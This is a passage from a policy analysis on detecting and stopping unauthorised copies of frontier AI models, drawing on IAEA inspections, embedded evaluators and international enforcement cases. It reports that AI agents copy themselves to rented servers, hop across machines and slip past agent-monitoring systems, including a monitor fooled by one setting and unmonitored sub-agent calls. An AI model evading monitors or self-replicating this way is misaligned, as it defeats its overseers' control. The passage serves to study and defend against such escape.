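| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the total amount of work matches the declaration | Low, because one copy uses so little |
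| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to reveal | Depends on whether anyone knows |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Depends on whether anyone knows |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | Uncertain, and hard for other countries to check |

The difficulty of detecting a single copy is clearest with power meters. At full load, 11,500 H100 chips draw about 8 megawatts. A copy of the trillion-weight model running on 13 of them draws about 9 kilowatts, or 0.11% of that. Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chips to suit cases where a small amount of undeclared computing doesn't matter, but it does matter when inspectors are looking for copies. Fitting a sensor to every chip would reduce the measurement error but could require millions of devices. Taps give more detail, but inspectors need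 the decryption key if the chips encrypt their traffic, and the strongest versions require new hardware next to the chips.

Built-in security features may be the most precise method, but they still have serious security problems. Until someone solves these, inspectors would have to rely more on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection can often replace technical tools that aren't ready. Here, inspectors could pick servers at random and ask an engineer to show what each is running. They might easily miss 13 chips, but an operator who wanted to hide a copy could not be sure that inspectors would miss it.

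After a clean inspection, the inspectors could report that the declared copies were in place and that they had found no sign of others, but they could not rule out a copy that left before their first visit or too slowly to notice. They might also discover a violation too late to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a weapon, which left time to respond to a violation. Brundage warns that the equivalent period for AI could be hours or even minutes. Two terabytes can be transferred over an ordinary fast connection in an afternoon, so an annual visit could deter copying but would rarely catch it in progress.

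Unannounced visits, which the IAEA and food inspectors already make, would help, since an operator could not hide violations beforehand. Charnock and colleagues point out that such visits are expensive in AI, because a developer may have to arrange security for the visitors at short notice or even pause a large training run.

### Protecting trade secrets

Companies will object that inspectors could steal the secrets they are there to protect. Similar objections have blocked inspections before. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The paper recommends limiting data centre inspections to the largest clusters of chips.

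Inspectors in other industries can see secrets without taking them away. At nuclear sites, IAEA inspectors keep to agreed points and government staff may accompany them. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank and can read its systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and cannot take copies away. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI, along with background checks and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor.

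A check for copies needs less access than most inspections. The fingerprint software can run inside the data centre and report only whether each file matches. The traffic counters record how much data left, but not what it contained. On-site visits may be safer than remote checks, which often require a developer to send login details over the internet. The main secret at risk is the list of where the weights are, which inspectors could read on site without taking it away.

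Developers also worry about what inspectors might find. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company could face the same demand. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept this risk, because assessments are meant to reveal problems. They also recognise that voluntary inspections could leave the companies that agree to them more exposed than those that refuse, which is a good argument for making inspections compulsory.

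### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Short visits suit a fixed inventory better than they suit agents whose permissions change from week to week. The alternative is to station outside evaluators at the company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, making it much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's systems, and also found a bug that had left calls to sub-agents unmonitored. An agent that exploited either weakness might have been able to copy weights unobserved.

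METR's work with Redwood Research on the Hugging Face break-in was more limited. The evaluators spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Brundage hopes that credible "AI auditors" will eventually help inspectors keep up with fast-moving systems, but this experience suggests that inspectors will need to check the AI auditors' work closely.

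In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". More than 100 people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible. The signatories want evaluators to be independent of the companies, to have the same access as highly privileged employees, and to keep their funding even if they reach unflattering conclusions. They also want each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, let them publish their methods and findings, and protect them from retaliation.

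Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want so much access. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first arrangements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will work at the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares the letter with the published terms, including those in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI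 safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and those quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | What the signatories want | What OpenAI has agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The same access as senior staff who do comparable work | Transluce gets a handful of models and selected records, and OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation (NPR) |
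| Publication | Findings and evidence, with brief, narrow redactions | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, and Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently (Mowshowitz) |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and workspace |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. These terms are reasonable for a pilot but fall well short of what Altman promised. The limit on publishing results about internal models is the most serious for self-replication, because the escape of an unreleased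 model would matter most. Transluce will at least give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the evaluators are independent. Many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and some of their leaders used to work at AI companies. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Charnock and colleagues respond that excluding everyone with past connections would be impractical because so few people have the necessary skills. They prefer disclosure, waiting periods and staff rotation.

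Those measures would help, but OpenAI would still control access. IAEA inspectors enter nuclear sites under a treaty and American resident nuclear inspectors work for the government, whereas the evaluators at OpenAI work under contracts with the company. Evaluators would be in a much stronger position if they had a legal right of entry and public funding. Their remit would also have to change, because the current assessments cover how models behave and whether monitors catch misbehaviour, but not where the weights are. Charnock and colleagues list the protection of weights as a possible extension.

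### Monitoring between visits

Inspectors are absent most of the time, and an escaped model may be running on a rented server they never visit. Cloud providers are well placed to notice it because they know who pays for their chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. To pass such a check, an agent would have to impersonate a person or company. Models struggled to pass identity checks in the 2025 RepliBench tests, though later models may do better.

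Identity checks work poorly when the agent uses a genuine account. In the earlier example of a model that rented a server in Brazil through its developer's account, the provider would have verified the developer and found nothing wrong. The provider could instead ask each business customer to name the employees who may approve new rentals, and confirm unusual orders with one of them. Providers that checked only customers renting hundreds of chips would also miss an open-weight model running on two. Checking everyone who rents an AI chip would cover that model, but would somewhat inconvenience students and small firms.

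Records of large outbound transfers would help investigators trace a copy. Many cloud providers already measure outgoing data so that they can bill for it. An inspector could match a large transfer out of a laboratory with one into a rented server, as the IAEA matches one country's exports with another's imports. The records would not show what was in an encrypted transfer, and many large transfers would be innocent. If a provider handled 10,000 transfers a day of more than 100 gigabytes each, and its software could explain 99.9% of them, its staff would still have ten a day to investigate.

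These records also raise the strongest privacy objection, because they show which organisations exchange data, how much and when. That could expose a journalist's source or a company's unannounced merger. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification can concentrate information and power, and they limit their own proposals to very large uses of computing partly for that reason. That limit would exclude most escaped copies. As a workable compromise, providers could keep only the volume, time and destination of each large transfer, delete the records after a fixed period, and release them only for a specific investigation.

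Electricity records raise fewer privacy concerns but reveal less. If a declared site uses more power than its registered chips could draw, it may have undeclared ones. The pattern of use can also suggest whether the chips are training a model or serving one, but it would not reveal one extra copy of a model.

Whistleblowers can reveal what meters don't record. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited on three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. With that many people involved, a company would struggle to keep a forbidden training run secret. But one employee can copy a model's files alone, and a model may copy itself without human help. Whistleblowers are therefore more useful for exposing a company that covers up an escape than for detecting the escape itself. The EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower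 protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Baker and colleagues suggest adding anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings between staff and inspectors.

### Which IAEA tools carry over

Krawec reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each, for both model development and computing hardware. She assessed how complex each tool would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to run it, and whether it could start within a year. Krawec discusses three tools in detail.

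| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of news, research, company announcements, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more about incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium |
| Physical Inventory Listing | Operators file a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

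The IAEA's database searches the web for material on nuclear technology and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard it, which may take each of them only five minutes to an hour a day. Krawec rates a version for AI highly because independent researchers could build one without permission from any government or company.

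Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating because it depends on companies' goodwill. Under the IAEA's scheme, states can report trade that their agreements don't cover, or report more often than they have to. AI developers already publish some safety information when they release a model, and Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could persuade them to publish more. The hardware inventory rates low because it needs a central authority with the power to demand it. Ansari's more favourable rating of chip registers is consistent with this because Ansari was rating the engineering.

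Krawec rates tools by how easy they would be to introduce, but the easier tools would generally tell an inspector less about copying. A public database might pick up a leaked model on a hosting site or a security firm's report of a strange intrusion, but it would not reveal a copy that ran on rented chips without attracting attention. The compulsory inventory would be more useful because inspectors could compare it with the hardware in the racks. More broadly, Krawec recommends combining public information, companies' own reports and outside inspections, as the IAEA does, so that errors in one can show up in another. Krawec also proposes an international research programme on verification, perhaps within an existing body such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

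### Sites nobody has declared

Inspectors can visit an undeclared data centre only if someone has found it. A large one is hard to hide. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 7 megawatts, excluding cooling, so the site needs heavy power lines and gives off heat that infrared satellite images may show. Its owner must also buy chips, network equipment and generators from suppliers who keep records. A country could put the machines underground or underwater, but Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have built underwater data centres, and their staff could disclose the project.

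Brundage considers the chip supply chain easier to watch than the nuclear one, because chip production depends on one leading chipmaker, TSMC of Taiwan, and one maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, ASML of the Netherlands. But Brundage expects monitoring to get much harder as it extends from the ten largest data centres to the largest hundred or thousand.

Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control agreements during the Cold War. The treaties of the early 1970s relied instead on this kind of remote detection, using satellites, seismographs and other intelligence. The 1972 treaty on missile defences also forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adopts that rule. Under the draft, the United States and China would each run an independent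 verification effort and receive all the data that the treaty's own monitoring body collects.

Mauricio Baker, who later led the 2025 report on verification, studied this history in 2023. He concluded that, with preparation, checking compliance with AI agreements need not be harder than the problems nuclear arms control had already overcome. He recommended developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial system early so that governments could extend it quickly. His conclusion applied mainly to AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips.

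International inspectors would probably depend on national intelligence agencies for many of their leads. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations this way, and intelligence led the agency to demand a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium work. But other countries can't easily check such information and may suspect its source. Intelligence can also leave important questions open. Brundage points out that in 2025 the United States and Israel broadly agreed about Iran's uranium enrichment but apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon.

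None of these methods would find a handful of chips. Thirteen H100s fit in a cupboard and use about as much electricity as three kettles, so they need no special power line and give off too little heat for a satellite to detect. Someone could buy them second-hand from an owner who has never heard of a chip register. Suppliers, satellites and spies can help find a site where a state is secretly training a frontier model, but a single stolen copy is more likely to be discovered through something it does, such as attacking other computers.

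## Enforcement after a violation is found

A fine punishes the company that let a model escape, but the copy keeps running until somebody stops the machine it is on, which may be in another country. When a government has broken an agreement on purpose, nobody in charge of the machine wants to stop it. Police have long experience of removing malicious software from other people's computers, and the IAEA has dealt with several governments that broke their safeguards agreements, both with mixed results.

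### Who can switch off a server

In the earlier example, a model rented a server in Brazil through its developer's own account, so the developer could log in and end the rental within minutes. If the model had opened an account under a false name, the developer would have to ask the cloud provider to end it. Providers' contracts usually let them suspend a customer for abuse without going to court, so a provider that believed the developer could act the same day. But the provider would have reason to be careful, because forging a request to stop an "escaped AI" would be an easy way to take a competitor offline. In 2021 hackers posing as police sent forged emergency requests to Apple and Meta, and both companies handed over customer data. Developers and providers would need to agree in advance on how to recognise a genuine request.

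If the provider refuses, someone needs legal power over the machine, and the new AI laws don't give anyone that power. The EU can order a developer to recall a model, but that order doesn't bind a company that only rents out the server. The American state laws mainly require plans and reports. A developer could try copyright law, as Meta did in 2023 when it sent takedown notices over its leaked language model, but the model stayed in circulation despite the notices. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights.

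Criminal courts have stronger powers. Since 2016 a US federal judge has been able to issue one warrant for remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. In April 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to delete backdoors that hackers had left on hundreds of American mail servers, and it notified the owners afterwards. In 2023 the FBI and European police took over the network behind Qakbot, a malicious program on more than 700,000 computers, and sent the infected machines a file that uninstalled Qakbot.

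Both operations worked because the malware accepted commands from whoever controlled its command channel. An AI agent might have no such channel, in which case police would have to break into each machine or find its owner. A worm like the one Guan and colleagues built would be easier to stop in one respect, because most infected machines would hold only a small agent program that depended on another infected machine with a suitable chip. Police could start with the machines that had those chips.

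### Evidence and seizure across borders

The Budapest Convention gives police in about 80 countries, including Brazil, a way to ask each other for help. Every member keeps a contact point open around the clock. American investigators could ask Brazil to have the host preserve the server's data for at least 60 days while they prepared a formal request for mutual legal assistance. That request goes from one country's central authority to the other's, then usually to a local court and the local police. The convention requires members to let their police copy data and make it inaccessible on the original machine, so investigators can request removal of the data as well as a copy for evidence.

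In 2014 the convention's committee found that countries typically took six to 24 months to answer formal requests. Preserving data is quicker, but it doesn't stop the instance.

The convention covers only criminal investigations, and if an agent rented a server and paid the bill, there may be no crime to investigate. A 2022 protocol speeds up help in emergencies, but it defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, and a copy that has harmed nobody would probably not qualify. Governments could close this gap by making it an offence to keep hosting an unauthorised copy after receiving an official notice. Police could then cite that offence in their requests, and a host that complied promptly would not be breaking the law.

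The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, would extend similar cooperation to countries outside the Budapest Convention. Russia and China both signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it, and would then let them share electronic evidence on any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use it against journalists, dissidents and security researchers. Its main benefit in pursuing an escaped copy would be an official contact in Moscow and Beijing. Both conventions let a government refuse a request that would harm its security or other essential interests, and a government could easily make that claim about a request involving a powerful AI model.

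Gathering evidence can also conflict with stopping the copy. A running instance keeps its recent instructions, and perhaps stolen passwords, in memory, and most of this is lost when the machine loses power. Investigators would do better to disconnect the machine from the network first, record its memory and then shut it down. But a full recording includes the weights, so the police would then hold another copy of a frontier model as evidence. A register of copies would have to list it, and a court would have to decide when the police must destroy it.

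### How far a copy could spread in the meantime

The Palisade chain made three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or a little over 50 minutes each. At 50 minutes per hop, a copy could make about 86 successive hops in 72 hours, the reporting period in New York's law. The table applies the same rate to other delays.

| Delay | Length | Successive hops |
|---|---|---|
| China's deadline for reporting a "relatively major" incident | 4 hours | 4 |
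| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours | 86 |
| The EU Code's deadline for self-exfiltration | 5 days | 144 |
| Median time before an organisation notices an intruder | 10 days | 288 |
| California's reporting deadline | 15 days | 432 |
| A fairly quick answer to a request for legal assistance | 6 months | more than 5,000 |

These figures assume that every target is as weak as those in the test, has the right chips and is at an address the agent already knows. In the simulated network, the smallest Qwen model succeeded in roughly one attempt in three. At that rate, if failures took as long as successes, each hop would take 150 minutes and the copy would make about 29 hops in 72 hours. Time spent searching for targets would reduce that number further, but nobody has measured by how much.

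The table could also understate the spread, because it follows a single line of copies. If every copy made another every 50 minutes, the total would double each time and pass 1,000 in under nine hours. At that speed, the agent would run out of vulnerable machines with suitable chips long before any reporting period ended. The reporting periods also start only when the developer learns of the incident, which may be days after the first copy.

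A reporting deadline therefore can't contain a fast-moving copy, although the report may help other companies look for it. Containment depends on letting technicians cut connections immediately and explain later. Waiting could leave only much worse choices. RAND studied how governments might respond to a rogue AI that had already spread worldwide, and found that the drastic technical options it considered would be risky and might not work.

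### Unwitting hosts and unwilling states

A company whose server an agent has broken into is a victim and will usually want the copy removed. But someone has to reach the company first, perhaps at a weekend and in another language. The company may also be unable to switch the server off safely. If the server processes scans for a hospital, the hospital needs time to move that work elsewhere, and investigators would have to settle for cutting the server's outside connections. A law that demands immediate shutdown should make the agent's developer pay for the owner's losses, since the owner didn't cause them. Otherwise owners will have a reason to dispute the evidence before they act.

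Foreign police could sometimes clean the machine remotely, as in the Qakbot operation. Many governments regard doing this without their consent as a violation of their sovereignty. The safest course is for each government to name, in advance, an official who can give permission at any hour.

Some governments won't help shut down a copy. Under a voluntary norm that UN members endorsed in 2015, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations, but many ransomware gangs have worked from Russia for years with little interference. Other countries can put pressure on the hosting company instead. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian hosting company that had served a ransomware gang. Dutch police then seized 127 of its servers, which they could reach because the servers were in Amsterdam. If a copy's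 servers are all in an uncooperative country, network operators elsewhere can still block traffic to and from them. That might limit the copy's spread, but the copy would keep running.

A government may also want to keep the copy. If an American frontier model turned up on a server in a rival country, that country would gain research worth hundreds of millions of dollars for free. Officials there could announce that they had shut the model down but keep the file, and be almost certain that no one could prove they had it.

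### From inspectors to the Security Council

The IAEA has a fixed procedure for a state that breaks its safeguards agreement. Inspectors report the violation to the agency's director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 countries that normally meets every few months. The board tells the state to correct the violation. It can cut off the agency's technical aid and report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can also suspend the state's membership rights if the board recommends it.

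Under the standard safeguards agreement, the board can refer a state if the agency is unable to verify that no material was diverted, even without proof of diversion. An agreement on AI copies would need a similar clause, because a government could otherwise keep inspectors out and then rely on the lack of evidence against it.

The IAEA can't punish anyone. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, concludes that enforcement often depends on the preferences of individual countries, especially the most powerful. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The General Assembly can't override a veto, but according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), since 2022 it has had to meet within ten working days of each one to debate it.

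### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq is the clearest case of successful disarmament, and the conditions were exceptional. An American-led coalition had just driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and no permanent member of the Security Council was protecting Iraq. In April 1991 the Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and kept severe trade sanctions in place until it did. That July the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement. Inspectors could go almost anywhere, though Iraqi forces once held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it leaving with documents. The inspectors destroyed the main nuclear weapons facilities, and by early 1994 the agency had removed the weapons-usable uranium.

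The sanctions did great harm to ordinary Iraqis, and they remained after most of the nuclear work was over. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The finding was accurate, but the United States and its allies invaded two weeks later.

North Korea shows what can happen when the violator has a powerful neighbour that does not want it to collapse. In early 1993 North Korea refused an inspection of suspected plutonium sites and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The IAEA's board then referred it to the Security Council, and North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme for several years. After the deal broke down, North Korea expelled inspectors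 in December 2002 and declared in January 2003 that it needed to give only the one remaining day's notice.

The board referred the case again in February 2003. China opposed punishment, and the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, 44 months after the referral, when North Korea had already tested a bomb. North Korea carried out five more tests despite further sanctions. In 2024 Russia, a permanent member of the Council, ended the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions by vetoing its extension. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, points out that the panel had documented Russia's own violations.

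### Iran

Iran has gone through the whole procedure twice. In 2002 an opposition group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites, and the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain work and, when Iran refused, imposed a series of sanctions. The sanctions helped bring Iran to negotiations, and in 2015 it accepted extensive inspections and limits on its programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the limits.

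The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed so that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September.

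By then the inspectors had lost access. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026). The United States joined the attack. Later that month Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). A second war began in February 2026. After the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, the IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026), but the bombed sites stayed closed to inspectors.

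On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the referral. Snapback had restored UN sanctions without being subject to a veto, but the two countries could still obstruct the monitoring of those sanctions. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reports that they effectively blocked the work of the UN committee overseeing the sanctions by rejecting its legitimacy. On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the committee's panel of experts, although 11 of the Council's 15 members had voted for it (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

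Inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites at the start of December 2026. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that in the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), they had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Rahman (2026) reports in *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* that on 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation repeated that inspections could not resume until the IAEA condemned the attacks.

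The IAEA last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). That is more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it has been unable to check this stock for about a year and a half.

Iran argues that the attacks caused its alleged non-compliance, and its ambassador to the agency called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The Western governments reply that Grossi sees no technical reason to keep inspectors away. Iran is legally required to admit them whether or not anyone condemns the strikes. Still, a government that expects another attack has an obvious reason not to help outsiders pinpoint its uranium.

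### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

Wasil compares the IAEA with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the ban on those weapons. OPCW inspectors have stronger powers on paper. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another, which can begin on as little as 12 hours' notice. No member had demanded one by 2024, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite retaliation.

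Enforcement against Syria had mixed results. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb, the United States and Russia agreed that Syria should give up its chemical weapons. Within a year Syria had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But its declaration was incomplete, and Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights. Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council prevented stronger action.

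In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil notes that Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but that the organisation had not opened an official investigation. Wasil still sees some value in such agreements, because inspectors provide information that governments trust, and an agreement that holds for some years can give safety research more time even if it later breaks down. This is a fair defence of a limit on developing powerful AI, but it is less persuasive for a limit on copies, because a single lapse can leave a copy in existence after everyone is complying again.

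### Why AI would be harder

The United States and China host the leading AI developers, and both can veto UN Security Council resolutions. Permanent members shielded other countries in the cases of Iran, North Korea and Syria, but with AI, the state most likely to break the rules could veto action against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. This problem has never arisen in the nuclear system because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets all five permanent members keep nuclear weapons.

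The procedure is also far too slow for model weights, which a state could copy within hours. Fifteen months passed between the board's finding against Iran and the referral, and Grossi addressed the Council on the matter seven weeks after that, on 27 October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In most nuclear cases, delay is dangerous but can be remedied, because uranium is in only one place at a time and a state can still hand it over. A state that had copied a model's weights and later wanted to comply could delete its copies, but it couldn't prove that it had deleted them all.

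Blame would also be harder to assign, because an AI model might appear in a country by accident, whereas enriched uranium does not. A government caught with an unauthorised copy could say that the model had copied itself there or that a foreign spy had planted it, and either might be true. An agreement could deal with part of this problem by requiring states to report any escaped copy they find and treating a prompt report as compliance. The accusation would then be that a state had kept the copy secret, which leaves more evidence, such as officials' messages and payments for chips.

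Governments have more reason to cooperate over an escape than over a deliberate breach. Brundage observes that people generally don't want AI to go rogue, whatever else they disagree about. The United States and China could therefore set up a direct line for tracing and stopping escaped copies without first agreeing on how to penalize each other. Each government might still be tempted to keep a rival's model, but neither could be sure of controlling a model that had escaped from its developer.

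### Sanctions, chip cut-offs and sabotage

Countries can impose sanctions without the Security Council. The dollar's role in world trade makes US sanctions powerful, and a small country that sheltered an escaped model might give way quickly, though a large one might not. In 2025 China answered US tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and both governments suspended some of their measures later that year. Sanctions can also be slow. The 2015 deal with Iran came more than eight years after the first UN sanctions on the country. The Iraqi case shows how much sanctions can harm people who have no say in the decision. They work best as a threat that a state can end by changing course, but a state that has already copied a model has less to offer in return.

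Cutting off chip supplies would be more precise. Because so few companies make the most advanced chips, a small group of governments could stop a violator from expanding its AI industry while leaving food, medicine and most other trade alone. If those governments agreed on the conditions beforehand, they could start within days. But the violator would keep the chips it already had, and running a copy of even a very large model may take only a dozen or so.

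The threat of cutting off chips is also weakest against China and the United States, where it matters most. The United States already restricts sales of its best chips to China, so it can't threaten to withhold those. It is also unlikely to cut off its own companies if it is the violator. Each cut-off also gives the target another reason to make its own chips.

This penalty would be much stronger if chips could be disabled remotely, because it would then reach machines already in use. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown features in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features and argued that they never should, since hackers could exploit them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but the danger is real, because anyone who stole the shutdown codes could disable hospitals and banks along with the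 violator's data centres. Few governments would buy chips that a rival could switch off, so remote shutdown would also be hard to introduce.

A state could sabotage a rival's AI project without anyone's consent. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in 2025 that fear of such sabotage could deter states from racing for dominance through AI. A rival could begin with covert cyberattacks on a threatening project and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The idea depends on training sites being large, visible and years in the building. Critics object that states might misjudge how close a rival was and start a war over a mistake, which would be especially dangerous between countries with nuclear weapons.

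Past attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of how well sabotage works. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, which Iran then replaced. The worm also copied itself onto roughly 100,000 computers, many outside Iran. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved towards the secret programme that inspectors uncovered ten years later. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants, but also ended the inspections that had tracked its uranium.

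Attacks are even less effective against model weights than against uranium. An attack on a data centre can interrupt a training run or stop thousands of instances, but it doesn't affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. A government that expected an attack would make extra copies and hide them, so the threat of sabotage could increase the number of hidden copies.

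## Proposals for an international agency and the dispute over the nuclear model

IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear plants in Japan and South Korea because those countries agreed to admit them in exchange for benefits. An international agency overseeing AI copies would also have to offer countries something in return. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several agencies since 2023, but most of the designs focus on training new models and include little about copying finished ones.

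### The nuclear bargains

The first plan for international control asked every country to give up dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed everything that could supply a bomb programme, including uranium mines. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would have given up its weapons once the controls were working, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

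*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals won't see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe take some encouragement from the attempt at international control, because between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive or extreme.

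The IAEA began by offering countries help with nuclear technology in return for limited inspections. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology help others use it for power and medicine. Its statute directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure as far as it can that its help serves no military purpose. The agency's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which proposes four institutions for governing AI.

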